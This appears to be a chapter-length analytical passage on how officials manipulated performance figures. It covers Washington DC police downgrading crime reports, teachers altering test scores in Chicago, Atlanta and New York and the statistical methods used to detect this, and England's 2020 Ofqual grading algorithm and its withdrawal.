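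Five days later, Democratic staff on the House Oversight Committee replied in *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025), pointing out that all eight commanders said crime had fallen since 2023. Commander F denied facing even indirect pressure to use the newer charges. Commander D thought officers would previously have recorded most endangerment cases as unlawful discharge of a gun, a lesser offence, so the new charge had made those records more severe. Commander B said a commander who hid crime would lose officers, because the chief would move them to districts that seemed to need them more.

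Both staffs chose which quotations to include, and the majority had not released the transcripts when the Democrats replied. The Republicans wrote that superiors had repeatedly instructed commanders to downgrade crimes, but the clearest instruction they quote concerns that one shooting. The Democrats wrote that the commanders consistently felt no pressure to downgrade, although Commander A had told the committee the opposite. Mayor Muriel Bowser counted 22 block quotations that criticised Smith's management, and according to Newsday (2025), she found that 20 of them came from two people.

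Commander D, who appears in both reports, denies any pressure to change classifications but agrees that commanders feared a transfer if their numbers rose. Both answers can be true, because if a chief punishes commanders for bad figures, some may falsify reports without being asked.

### Prosecutors, internal affairs and the inspector general

Jeanine Pirro, the US Attorney for the District of Columbia and a Trump appointee, ran a separate investigation. Her staff read nearly 6,000 police reports and spoke to more than 50 witnesses. In December 2025 she announced that police had misclassified a significant number of reports, which made crime look lower than it was. She said Trump must therefore have reduced crime more than people had thought. She decided against charges because the conduct "does not rise to the level of a criminal charge", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pirro says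 MPD statistics were manipulated but decides against pursuing charges*.

A draft of her office's findings had already leaked. The blog ayeshanews925 (2025) reposted a story by NBC4 Washington, a local television station, with some of the figures. Investigators had checked 191 reports of aggravated assault and judged about a third (roughly 63) to be misclassified. The Democrats reviewed the same draft and counted only ten aggravated assaults that should have been assaults with a dangerous weapon, the charge that enters the daily count. By that count, most of the errors did not keep an armed assault out of the daily figures. Reports marked "pending investigation" looked worse, because 68% were wrong and some of them concerned robberies and assaults.

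According to Fox 5 DC's *MPD crime data reportedly skewed amid 'culture of coercive fear'*, the draft blamed a "culture of coercive fear" under Smith, but witnesses also described deliberate downgrading in the years before she took over.

The police department has not released its investigators' 554-page report, but reporters have read it. The investigators linked 19 officers to misconduct, 13 of whom faced possible dismissal, according to The Washington Times (2026). One captain admitted that he had improperly labelled crimes as less serious, and blamed "extreme pressure and maltreatment from command staff". He had downgraded 360 theft reports to taking property without right, the same charge that the Fourth District had used in 2018. Pulliam, who had reclassified 157 offences, told investigators that he did so for accuracy. A lieutenant said everyone knew that the Seventh District was "cooking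 the books", but this claim has the same weakness as the New York survey.

Smith did not speak to the investigators and has repeatedly denied manipulating statistics. NOTUS's *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting* reported that the investigators did not find that she had personally ordered anyone to misclassify a crime.

In May 2026 the department put the 13 officials on leave and served them with notices of proposed discipline. "No one was fired," interim chief Jeffery Carroll said at a news conference, according to WTOP's *Multiple high-ranking DC police leaders placed on leave after crime stats probe*. Newsday (2026) reported that two of the officials had left the department by late July and the other 11 were still on leave.

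The inspector general published his report on 28 July 2026, after Bowser asked for an inquiry that she hoped would be less biased. His inspectors examined the department's policies, training, supervision and access to records between 2015 and 2025. They did not test whether officers had classified particular incidents correctly or whether the published figures were reliable. They read 107 reports that supervisors had sent back and found that 66 lacked an adequate narrative or other required information. These omissions are evidence of careless paperwork, but they do little to show whether crimes were downgraded.

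The most important finding concerns the Staff Review Unit, whose examiners worked outside the patrol hierarchy. They compared the offence on each report with the officer's narrative and could reject the report if the two did not match. The department closed the unit around 2013 during a change of computer systems and never replaced it, though two standing orders still assigned it work. Checking then fell to district supervisors, who worked under commanders accountable for the totals. Tighter passwords alone would not have restored input integrity, because many of the people who could change a report were authorised to use the system.

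Carroll's department accepted all five of the inspectors' recommendations. It planned a new branch in which sergeants and officers would be reviewing reports by late August 2026, and expected the branch to be fully operational by the new year.

### Intent, error and weak control

The captain's admission and the testimony about 2018 are enough to show that some officers in Washington deliberately downgraded crimes. Neither piece of evidence came from Congress or the US Attorney.

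It is much less clear how common the practice was. Police often have good reason to reclassify a crime, for example when a camera contradicts a witness, and even Commander A did not think changes were necessarily cause for alarm. Jeff Asher, an analyst who compiles crime data from across the United States, told FactCheck.org that leaders have pressed officers to lower the count in many cases, but that this is relatively rare. He said in *Assessing Claims About the Reliability of D.C. Crime Data* (2025) that underreporting more often has a benign cause.

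Honest mistakes should make some crimes look too serious and others not serious enough. Comparing the number of wrongly upgraded reports with the number of downgraded ones would therefore help to separate error from intent, but accounts of the investigations focus on the downgraded ones. Weak control can explain why nobody stopped the downgrading for so long, but not why a captain would choose the same uncounted charge 360 times.

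The pressure to reclassify crimes came from managers and publicity. A chief humiliated commanders at briefings, and the mayor, the press and eventually the White House all quoted a daily crime count. Some police forces use software that predicts crime from such reports, but there is little evidence that an algorithm prompted the reclassification, and the witnesses in Washington blamed their superiors. Commanders used the figures to decide where to send patrols, and several gave this as a reason to keep the figures accurate.

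### Whether crime fell anyway

Washington's police recorded 5,336 violent crimes in 2023, 3,467 in 2024 and 2,473 in 2025, according to Marimon's *Reported Violent Gun Crime Trends*. That is a fall of 54% in two years, and the known manipulation is too small to account for it. Even if all of Pulliam's 157 changes had hidden violent crimes in 2024, they would explain only about 8% of that year's fall. By comparison, police in Los Angeles misclassified some 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012, which lowered the city's violent crime rate by 7%, according to the Washington Free Beacon.

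Homicide is the hardest crime to reclassify. Homicides in Washington fell by 32% in 2024 and by a further 31% in 2025 up to mid-December, a total fall of 53%. Asher found that the police figures for murder closely followed those of the Gun Violence Archive, an independent database, and the health department's count of firearm injuries. Bowser pointed out in her reply to the committee that hospital visits for such injuries fell by 33% in the first ten months of 2025. Police commanders cannot edit hospital records, so these counts provide an independent check on the police figures.

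The figures for assault deserve less trust. *Assessing Claims About the Reliability of D.C. Crime Data* also cites Asher's view that the department's public data probably exaggerated the fall in crime, although its reports to the FBI seemed sound. According to Particle.news' *Pirro Accuses D.C. Police of Deflating Crime Stats After DOJ Review*, the police reported a drop of 35%, while the FBI's figures showed roughly 10%. The FBI counts more kinds of assault, so the gap might mean that officers had moved armed assaults into lesser categories, or just that lesser assaults had fallen more slowly.

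Later figures suggest that officers had been leaving aggravated assaults out of the statistics. In the first half of 2026, after the investigations and new training on classification, recorded aggravated assaults were 45% higher than a year earlier, while homicides were 41% lower and robberies 20% lower. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Crime in Washington, DC* (2026) compares the rise in assaults with an average fall of 2% in other American cities. If the true number of aggravated assaults in Washington did not change, the police had been missing about 31 of every 100 they would now record. Part of the increase may be real, and officers who fear discipline may now choose the heavier charge when in doubt. Recorded violence also rose in England after inspectors began to check how the police recorded crime.

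Even after this jump, the rate of aggravated assault was 21% lower than in the first half of 2019. Violent crime in Washington therefore almost certainly fell, though probably by less than the police announced.

Hospital records and murder databases cannot help check theft figures, though the evidence of deliberate relabelling is strongest for theft. Emergency calls could provide a partial check, since a separate agency records them. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General recommended comparing the calls with police reports, partly to find incidents that were missing altogether. The police declined, saying that dispatchers use broad categories and are not trained in the criminal code. In its published response, the office asked them to reconsider.

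## Test scores altered by teachers in Chicago, New York and Atlanta

Researchers have been able to check test scores more closely than crime figures because schools can retest pupils. They found that staff had altered scores in Chicago, Atlanta and New York.

From 1996 Chicago put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading. Pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades also needed minimum scores in reading and mathematics to move up a year. New York pupils needed minimum marks in five subjects to graduate from high school. In Atlanta test scores helped determine whether a school had made adequate progress under federal law, and the school district also set its own targets.

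For pupils, these rules were nearly automatic. Chicago pupils who scored below the minimum went to summer school, retook the test in August, and normally repeated the year if they failed again. Officials had more discretion over schools. Chicago could close a school on probation and dismiss or reassign its staff, but by 2002 it had not done this to any elementary school.

### Two signs of an altered answer sheet

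Each May, Chicago's elementary pupils took the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice test with one section on reading and three on mathematics. School staff then "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones, so they had a legitimate reason to work on the sheets with an eraser.

*Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) estimates how many Chicago teachers changed their pupils' answers. Jacob and Levitt had every answer that pupils in the third to seventh grades gave between 1993 and 2000. They did not have the paper answer sheets, so they could not count erasures and looked for two other signs of tampering.

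One is a jump in scores that does not last. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain against other classes in the same subject, grade and year, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a class's rank is *r*₁ this year and the same pupils' rank is *r*₂ the next year, its score is

*r*₁² + (1 − *r*₂)².

A class that ranks 0.98 and then 0.05 scores 1.86 out of a possible 2, while one that ranks 0.98 and then 0.60 scores only 1.12 because its pupils kept learning.

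The other sign is an odd pattern of answers. Jacob and Levitt used each pupil's background and scores in other years to predict how likely the pupil was to choose each answer. They then searched each class for the block of identical answers to consecutive questions that was least likely to arise by chance. They also measured how closely the pupils' answers agreed overall, whether the agreement was concentrated on a few questions, and whether pupils got hard questions right and easy ones wrong, compared with others who had the same total score. They ranked every class on all four measures, squared the ranks and added them up.

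In one class, over half the pupils gave the same answers to nine consecutive questions near the end of the test. The class's average score rose that year by the equivalent of 1.7 years of learning, then fell the following year. The few pupils who did not share those answers made normal progress throughout.

Neither sign is enough by itself. If a class of six pupils gains 1.8 years' worth of learning when the usual gain is 1.0, any of three things might have happened.

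| What happened | Answers to the last nine questions | Gain this year | Gain next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher corrected four answer sheets | Same for four pupils | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Pupils guessed luckily | Different for every pupil | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Teacher had taught that topic very well | Same for four pupils | 1.8 | 1.0 |

Lucky guesses can produce unusual scores and good teaching can produce unusual answer patterns, but only a class whose teacher altered the answer sheets shows both.

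An honest class will occasionally show both signs by coincidence, so Jacob and Levitt estimated how often that should happen and subtracted it. Suppose 3% of honest classes have an extreme rise and fall in scores, 3% have extremely odd answers, and the two are unrelated. Then about 0.9 of every 1,000 honest classes would show both signs by chance (1,000 × 0.03 × 0.03). If 12 classes actually show both, about 11 of them cheated, though nobody can be certain which. Jacob and Levitt took the honest rates from classes that were only slightly more suspicious than average, where there should be few cheats.

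The method assumes that the two signs stay almost unrelated among honest classes with very odd answers. Jacob and Levitt tested it on imaginary classes made by shuffling pupils at random, and it found no cheating. This rules out the possibility that the calculation alone produced their findings. But shuffling also separates pupils who shared an unusual teacher, so the test can't rule out that honest but unusual teaching produces both signs.

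The later loss of gains is better evidence of cheating. Among the tenth of classes with the largest reading gains, those with unremarkable answers kept 81% of their extra gain a year later, while those whose answers were among the oddest 1% kept less than 13%. The cause was probably something about the class rather than pupils copying from each other, because a pupil who belonged to a suspicious block one year was hardly more likely to belong to one the next.

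### How often staff cheated, and for whom

Jacob and Levitt estimate that staff cheated on any given section of the test in 1.1% to 2.1% of classes, depending on the cut-offs used. They estimate that staff cheated on at least one of the four sections in 3.4% to 5.6% of classes each year. They summarise this as 4 to 5%, or about 200 classes, and consider it a minimum.

The figure covers only serious cheating. It leaves out teachers who allowed extra time and those who filled in blanks at random, which seems to have been common. In some classes, almost every answer sheet ended in a long string of Bs. The method also misses much of the cheating it looks for, and it is much better for estimating how many teachers cheated than for proving that a particular teacher did. Jacob and Levitt tested it by altering real answer sheets, correcting six answers for half the pupils in a class. It caught over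 half the classes when they changed consecutive questions, but only a little over a third when they scattered the changes. When they simulated the same gain from good teaching, it flagged fewer than 3% of classes. But it wrongly flagged nearly 40% when they simulated an exceptionally good teacher, with nine more right answers for every pupil.

After the 1996 rules, cheating rose in low-scoring classes, which the rules affected most. In a class whose past results were one standard deviation below average, the chance of cheating on a section rose by 0.43 percentage points with probation and by about 0.65 with the promotion rule, both large increases compared with the average of 1.1%. Cheating did not change in classes one standard deviation above average. Before 1996, cheating teachers tended to help their better pupils. Afterwards they shifted towards weaker ones, which is consistent with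 trying to get pupils over a low threshold.

The Chicago Reporter quoted a suggestion that teachers were responding to the risk of probation, not the prospect of summer school for their pupils. The estimates in *Rotten Apples* show that they responded to both. The promotion rule had no obvious effect on a teacher's pay or job, so some teachers may have been protecting their pupils rather than themselves.

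Cheating also depended on opportunity, as the earlier model of one reporter's choice predicts. Teachers of mixed-grade classes, who needed two different sets of answers, were 65% less likely to cheat. Teachers who supervised their own pupils during the test were about 50% more likely to cheat.

### The 2002 retest

In spring 2002 Arne Duncan, the head of Chicago's schools, asked Jacob and Levitt to help choose classes for a retest, as they describe in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002). The following year's scores did not exist yet, so they had to choose using the 2002 score gains and answers. Three to four weeks after the original test, trained staff from the district's accountability office gave 117 classes a different version of it and guarded the answer sheets closely, so the retest was an independent measure.

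A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year on the scale in this table.

| Group | Classes | Reading gain, 2001 to 2002 | Change in reading on retest | Change in mathematics on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, odd answers | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 | −10.7 |
| Ordinary gains, odd answers | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous accusations | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 | not retested |
| Large gains, normal answers | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | −3.3 |
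| Chosen at random | 24 | 14.5 (both subjects) | −2.3 (both subjects) | −2.3 (both subjects) |

Some pupils may not have tried very hard on the retest, because staff told them it would not affect them. But low effort should have lowered scores in every group. Classes with large gains and normal answer patterns kept their gains in reading, while scores in the classes most suspected of cheating fell by more than a year's worth of learning.

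The retest removed the inflation and showed that classes with ordinary gains but odd answers on the first test had gained only 7.8 points in reading over the year, about half the normal amount. Jacob and Levitt conclude that the teachers of these classes had taught badly and cheated to hide it.

The mathematics results are less clear. Even on the retest, the main suspect classes had gained 19.3 points since 2001, more than the district average of 16.9. Some of them had probably learned a lot, and Jacob and Levitt had selected them partly for their large gains. The method would not have flagged any of the four classes that anonymous callers had reported, based on their scores and answers, yet their reading scores fell on average on the retest.

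Of the four measures of odd answers, pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong best predicted a fall in scores. Identical blocks of answers predicted it rather poorly, although they look like strong evidence of cheating.

The district investigated 29 classes whose scores had fallen by more than a year's worth of learning. It fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals, according to The Chicago Maroon. In the previous decade it had punished staff for cheating on this test only once or twice.

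### Pupils whose scores did not count

Chicago's official results excluded some special education and bilingual pupils who took the test. Staff seem to have known who these pupils were, since cheating teachers were less likely to alter these pupils' answers. Cheating was also about 20% more likely in a class when the share of its pupils whose scores counted was ten percentage points higher.

A school can exploit such an exemption without altering any answers. Suppose that 28 of its 200 pupils reach the national norm in reading. That is 14%, which would put a Chicago school on probation. If it moves 14 weak pupils into an exempt category, it has 28 out of 186, or just over 15%, and avoids probation. This selection may well be legal, because deciding which children need special education is a matter of judgement. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*,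 cite work by Figlio and Getzler, by Cullen and Reback, and by Jacob as evidence that some American schools changed who took the tests once the results counted. A retest like Chicago's would not expose this practice, since the remaining pupils would do just as well again. An inspector would have to check whether the number of exempt pupils rose after the rule came in.

### Erased answers in Atlanta

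Georgia had the answer sheets themselves, which Jacob and Levitt lacked. After the state's multiple-choice tests in spring 2009, a testing company scanned the sheets of every elementary and middle school pupil and counted the answers changed from wrong to right. It flagged any class whose count was more than three standard deviations above the state average for the same grade and subject.

The Governor's Special Investigators' *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools* puts the odds of a class having enough erasures to be flagged by coincidence at one in 370. Across a whole state, some innocent classes would still be flagged, so the clustering of flagged classes in particular schools was stronger evidence. More than a fifth of classes were flagged in 52 of Atlanta's 90 elementary and middle schools, compared with only 54 of the roughly 1,800 schools in the rest of Georgia.

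The investigators used these figures to decide whom to question and then conducted more than 2,100 interviews. They found cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined and identified 178 educators involved, including 38 principals. Eighty-two of the 178 confessed.

At Parks Middle School in Atlanta, a teacher slit the plastic around the test booklets with a razor blade, copied the tests, and resealed the plastic with a lighter. The school's testing coordinator would not allow cheating, so the principal found reasons to get him out of the building. Before altering the answer sheets in the coordinator's office, the teacher photographed the room to put everything back exactly where it had been. In the principal's first year, the share of eighth-graders who met the state standard in mathematics rose from 24% to 86%. The testing company flagged 89.5% of the school's classes for suspicious erasures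 in 2009 and 4% in 2010. By then, the press had taken an interest and the state had sent observers to some of the city's schools.

The pressure on teachers in Atlanta came largely through managers, as it did in Washington's police and less so with Colombia's poverty score. Pressure to meet targets was the main cause of the cheating, according to the Office of Governor Nathan Deal's *Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe* (2011), which also describes a culture of fear and retaliation. One principal made a teacher whose students had low scores crawl under a table at a staff meeting. Thousands of children missed out on remedial teaching because their false scores were too high to qualify.

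Prosecutors indicted 35 educators, and 21 of them pleaded guilty to less serious crimes before the trial, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Twelve stood trial, and in April 2015 a jury convicted 11 of them of racketeering. The superintendent, Beverly Hall, also faced charges but died a month before the verdict. The initial prison terms ran from one to seven years, according to The Texas Tribune's *Teachers in Atlanta Cheating Scandal Sentenced* (2015), but the judge later shortened some of them. Two of those convicted lost their appeals and went to prison in 2018, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta Public Schools cheating scandal*. The last five apologised and gave up their appeals in exchange for staying out of prison.

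### Lenient marking in New York

New York's high school pupils take the Regents Examinations, which are marked out of 100. For years a pupil needed at least 55 in all five core subjects for the lowest diploma and at least 65 in all five for the more prestigious Regents Diploma. The state gradually withdrew the lower diploma, and most pupils who started high school from 2008 onwards needed at least 65 in all five to graduate. Until 2012 teachers marked their own school's papers, and in mathematics and science they had to mark every paper that scored between 60 and 64 a second time.

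Dee and colleagues studied 1.6 million test papers that New York City pupils took between 2004 and 2010. They used the same smooth-curve method as the study of Spanish towns and found too few papers just below each threshold and too many at or just above it. They estimate that teachers raised the scores on 43.9% of the papers that would otherwise have fallen just short, or about 6% of all papers. They found the practice in every sizeable group of schools.

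In mathematics and science, the extra papers scored exactly 55 or 65. In English, one more point for an essay usually added four to the final mark, so a teacher who wanted to raise a 63 to at least 65 had to give it a 67. The bunching in English therefore spread over several marks, and checking only for a pile at 65 would have underestimated it.

The second marking probably did more than correct honest mistakes, because corrections should lower marks as well as raise them, and they shouldn't stop at exactly the mark a pupil needs. The city's tests for younger pupils also had important thresholds, but the state marked those tests centrally, and their results show no bunching.

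In New York, the practice of raising marks just below 65 fell sharply within two years of becoming public. The Wall Street Journal published an analysis of the marks in February 2011, and in May the state told schools to stop re-marking papers that fell just short. In June 2012, about half of New York City's high schools joined a trial in which teachers at central sites marked papers from other schools. A year later, every high school in the city used central marking. The percentages in this table are the shares of papers just below 65 that teachers raised.

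| Exam date | Marking arrangements | Schools in the 2012 trial | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2010 | Own school, with re-marking | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| June 2011 | Own school, no re-marking | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| June 2012 | Central marking in trial schools only | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| June 2013 | Central marking everywhere | About zero | About zero |

The big fall in score manipulation in 2011 followed both the ban and the newspaper story, so embarrassment may explain part of the drop. The 2012 result is easier to interpret because the two groups of schools differed mainly in who marked the papers. Central marking removed the manipulation that remained after the ban, but nobody knows whether it would have worked as well without the ban.

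Dee and colleagues compared pupils with marks around 65 before and after the reforms to find out who had gained from raised marks. They used pupils with safely higher marks to estimate what would have happened without the reforms. First-time passes in the affected group fell by about 27 percentage points, and graduation fell by 4.6 points. Dividing 4.6 by 27 implies that a raised mark increased a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points.

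Of every 100 pupils whose mark a teacher would have raised to a pass, about 50 passed a later attempt within two years and graduated with an ordinary diploma. Another 23 would not have graduated even with the raised mark. About 17 failed to graduate because nobody raised their mark. The remaining 10 did better without the raised mark, because they studied the subject again, passed, and completed the courses for an advanced diploma. This last estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 5. Across the city, raised marks produced about 1,000 extra graduates a year.

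Teachers do not seem to have raised scores to help their schools. In 2001 and 2002, before schools were judged on these results under federal or city rules, teachers were already raising 60% of the papers that fell just short, compared with 42% in 2008–2010. They raised 43% of such papers at schools the city had graded D or F, and 42% at those graded A or B. In a randomised experiment, the city paid schools up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting targets based partly on these exams. Teachers raised 41% of such papers at schools in the experiment and 44% at the comparison schools. They did much the same in optional subjects, where a pass could improve a pupil's diploma but was not needed to graduate.

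Dee and colleagues conclude that teachers altered scores mostly to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing. They infer this by ruling out other motives, since their data do not identify individual markers, but it fits the evidence well. In the earlier model, the gain *b* was the teacher's satisfaction at seeing a pupil pass. Sending the papers to strangers removed that gain, which abolishing school grades and bonuses would not have done.

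Among pupils who fell just short of a cutoff, teachers were less likely to raise the marks of those who had broken school rules or missed more than 20 days of school. They were also less likely to raise the marks of Black and Hispanic pupils, partly because of which schools these pupils attended and partly because of differences within the same school.

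## England's 2020 exam algorithm and the grades it refused to trust

New York ended lenient marking by sending exam papers to markers who did not know the pupils. England could not do this in 2020 because the government cancelled the summer exams in March to slow the spread of Covid-19. Ofqual, the exam regulator, instead asked schools for the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved in each subject and a ranking of the pupils from strongest to weakest. Schools knew that both would go into a national statistical model, but Ofqual did not publish the model's full workings until results day.

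Ofqual expected teachers' grades to be too high. Its report *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* summarised earlier studies, which had found that teachers' predictions were right about half the time, too optimistic about a third of the time and too pessimistic in the remaining sixth. But the predictions correlated strongly with the actual grades (0.76 to 0.85), so teachers ranked pupils well even when they got the level wrong. The education secretary had also told Ofqual to keep the spread of grades close to that of previous years. Ofqual therefore built a rule that relied on teachers' rankings and ignored their grades, except in small classes. Exam boards applied the rule automatically, and a school that disagreed with a grade could appeal only after the results came out.

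### From a school's past results to a pupil's grade

Ofqual's worked example is a school with 35 pupils taking one A level, the exam that English pupils take at 18 and universities use for admission. Grades run from A* to E, with U for a fail. Over the previous three years, 42.7% of the school's pupils in the subject had achieved a B or better, and the model started from that share.

The next step allowed for a stronger or weaker year group, judging by GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at 16. A national table showed how pupils with given GCSE results had usually done in the subject. According to the table, 38.3% of the school's earlier pupils should have reached at least a B, compared with 43.7% of the 2020 group. Only 89% of the 2020 group had usable GCSE records, so the model counted only 89% of the difference. In symbols, the predicted share *P* is

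*P* = *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*),

where *c* is the school's past share, *p* and *q* are the shares that the table predicts for the earlier and the current pupils, and *r* is the proportion with GCSE records, taken from whichever group has the lower one. Here *P* is 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3), or 47.5%.

The algorithm then assigned grades by rank. Since 47.5% of 35 is 16.6, the top 17 pupils received a B or better. Three got an A*, the next five an A and the next nine a B. Because a few of the school's earlier pupils had failed, the pupil in last place received a U, whether the teachers had predicted a U or a C. Finally, the exam boards adjusted the national grade boundaries in each subject to match a national prediction, which moved some borderline pupils up or down.

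Past results are a poor guide when only a few pupils take a subject, so Ofqual gave teachers' grades more weight in small classes. It measured class size as the harmonic mean of the number of pupils entered in 2020 and the total entered in the earlier years. This average is low if either number is low. If the mean was below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades. Above 15, the teachers' grades had no influence, and between 5 and 15 their weight fell steadily as the mean rose. For a class of 6 at a school that had entered 18 pupils over the previous three years, the harmonic mean is 9, so the teachers' grades had a weight of (15 − 9)/10, or 60%.

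This exemption helped some pupils much more than others. In Latin, 72% of schools had classes small enough to be fully exempt from the model, and the share of A grades or better was nearly 20 percentage points above the national prediction. In psychology, 8% of schools had such classes, and the share was half a point above the prediction. Private schools also gained. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), about 8% of their A-level entries were in exempt classes, compared with 0.6% at sixth-form colleges, which are large state colleges for 16- to 18-year-olds. Under the model, the share of A grades or better rose by 5.4 points at private schools and by 0.2 points at sixth-form colleges.

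### The results and the reversal

Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August 2020. Four days later, after a public outcry, Ofqual announced that each pupil would get the teachers' grade or the model's grade, whichever was higher. The table shows the share of A-level entries in England that reached each grade. (The last column adds the increases that Ofqual reported to the 2019 figures.)

| Grade | 2019 exams | Teachers' estimates | After the model | After its withdrawal |
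|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or better | 25.2% | 37.7% | 27.6% | 38.1% |
| B or better | 51.1% | 64.9% | 53.8% | 65.4% |
| C or better | 75.5% | 87.0% | 78.0% | 87.5% |

The model lowered 39.1% of the teachers' estimates, nearly always by a single grade. It raised 2.2% and left the rest unchanged. Most pupils take several subjects, so about two in three had at least one estimate lowered. The number of pupils who took three A levels and got an A* in all of them was 3,007 in 2019. It would have been 2,996 under the model, but was 7,754 after the model was withdrawn.

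### A cautious school and a generous one

Suppose two schools each have 20 pupils taking history. At both, 20% of earlier pupils got an A, 30% got a B and 50% got a C, and this year's pupils are as able as earlier ones. One school's teachers are cautious and the other's are generous. Without the final national adjustment, the pupils' grades would be as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious school submits | 3 | 6 | 11 |
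| Generous school submits | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Each school gets from the model | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Cautious school after the withdrawal | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Generous school after the withdrawal | 9 | 8 | 3 |

The model raises two grades at the cautious school and lowers twelve at the generous one, so the generous school gains no advantage. Ofqual gave fairness between schools as the model's main purpose, ahead of keeping down the national total. The model's withdrawal undid that fairness, leaving pupils at the cautious school with four As and pupils at the generous school with nine, although the two groups might have been equally good.

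Ofqual had considered a gentler formula that gave teachers' grades some weight in every class. If each of these schools had entered 60 pupils over the previous three years, the harmonic mean would be 30 and the weight would be 6/(30 + 6), or one sixth. The generous school would then have received about five As and the cautious school four. Ofqual rejected this formula because teachers' grades would still have shifted results noticeably at fairly large schools. In Frankel and Kartik's example, the best rule also kept a reduced weight on the suspect figure, though their rule-maker had no past results to use.

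Schools could still manipulate the ranking. A school could not gain overall, since moving one pupil up moved another down, but it could favour some pupils over others. Private candidates, who take exams at a school that has not taught them, were the obvious ones to lose out, because a school might have ranked them last to save the better grades for its own pupils. Ofqual removed this motive by having the exam boards grade the school's own pupils first and then give each private candidate a grade consistent with those of the pupils ranked just above and below.

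### Why the estimates were too high

A teacher can predict too many high grades overall without giving any one pupil an unreasonable grade. If ten pupils each have an even chance of a B or a C, a B is a fair prediction for any one of them, but a teacher who predicts a B for all ten has predicted about twice as many Bs as an exam would produce. Every year some pupils have a bad exam day, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. Ofqual interviewed more than 50 teaching staff, and nearly all said they had graded pupils on what they should be able to achieve, without allowing for bad days.

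People who had inflated grades on purpose might have given the same answer, so the size of the excess is a useful check. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, by Stratton, Zanini and Noden, found that the 2020 estimates were about half a grade above the results of earlier years. It also cites a 1994 study by Delap, which found that teachers' ordinary predictions for university applications were about half a grade too high. The excess in 2020 was about the usual size, although the grades now mattered far more. The usual excess may itself be partly deliberate, since an optimistic prediction helps a pupil get a university offer and has no downside for the teacher.

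The exemption for small classes offers another test of whether schools manipulated their estimates. Higher estimates could do much good only in those classes, so a school that understood the rule and wanted to exploit it would have inflated those estimates and not the others. Stratton and colleagues found that estimates were only marginally more generous in small classes, and suggest that teachers there had less past data to go on. The test is weaker than it looks, however, because schools submitted their grades before Ofqual had published the cut-offs.

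Subjects with more coursework had some of the largest grade increases. Pupils usually do better in coursework than in exams, so teachers who relied on coursework would have overestimated grades in good faith. Schools also had less reason than usual to inflate grades, since the government was not going to judge them on their 2020 results.

*Centre Judgements* (Holmes, Churchward and colleagues, 2021) surveyed staff who had made the estimates. The education journalist Booth reports that a third of the 1,234 respondents felt "undue pressure" on their judgement, and that some blamed their school's leaders. The pressure was not necessarily to raise grades, because some leaders revised their teachers' grades to bring them closer to the school's past results.

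Most of the excess looks like ordinary optimism, with teachers giving many students a small benefit of the doubt. A minority of schools may have inflated their grades deliberately, though this would hardly change national averages. Whether the inflation was deliberate had limited importance for the design of the rule, because honest optimism that varies from school to school distorts comparisons as much as cheating does.

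### Improving schools and unusual pupils

Now suppose a better history teacher had arrived at the generous school, and its pupils really would have earned nine As. The school would have submitted the same grades, and the model would still have given it four As.

Ofqual knew about this problem and asked the public whether the model should carry forward a school's recent trend. It decided against this, partly because steady trends are rare. In an earlier analysis of GCSE results, only 0.8% of schools had improved by more than the national average in both 2015 and 2016. This is a good argument against extrapolating, but the model still missed any school that improved for the first time in 2020, because only the teachers knew about the improvement and they had no way to get that information into the model.

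A brilliant pupil at an ordinary school was in the same position. If hardly anyone there had ever achieved an A*, the model would probably predict none, and the top-ranked pupil would get an A. *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020* describes how Ofqual tried to find such pupils before the results came out. Of 718,276 A-level entries, Ofqual flagged 0.4% (roughly 2,900) when it looked for unusually strong earlier results and 0.3% (roughly 2,200) when it looked for unusually high grades from teachers.

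The model could not identify which pupils deserved a higher grade than it gave them. Suppose a school submits an A* for its best pupil and the model gives an A. The teachers may be right that the pupil is exceptional, or they may be generous, in which case the exam would also have produced an A. The ranking, the past results and the submitted grade are the same in both cases. Ofqual had decided that it could not trust the teachers' grades, so it could hardly use them to pick out the exceptions. It was relying on appeals, in which schools could present other evidence about a pupil. Ofqual's *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020) calls this process essential, but the model's grades were withdrawn before anyone used it.

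The National Reference Test provides an independent check on the model's accuracy in GCSE English and mathematics. A sample of pupils take it some months before the exams, and their results have no consequences for them. In 2019, the test and the English exam agreed on whether a pupil had reached grade 4 in 76.0% of cases. In 2020, the test agreed with the model's grades in 77.0% of cases and with the final grades, which were mostly the teachers', in 75.7%.

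The model corrected for generous grading. The share of pupils who reached grade 4 in English but fell short on the test was 16.4% in 2019, 15.9% under the model and 20.4% in the final grades. But the model was barely better than the teachers at placing individual pupils. Of Ofqual's six comparisons across the two subjects, only one showed a gap in agreement too large to explain by chance.

The evidence for A-levels is rougher but similar. When Ofqual tested the model on 2019 data, its grades were within one grade of the real result for more than 90% of pupils in 51 of 55 subjects. In a 2005 study by Dhillon, teachers' ordinary predictions were within one grade for 91% of results.

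### Teachers' grades in 2021

England cancelled its exams again in 2021 and this time used teachers' grades without a model to override them. Teachers judged the standard each pupil had reached on the material the school had taught, rather than forecasting an exam result. They had to support each grade with work by the pupil that outsiders could check.

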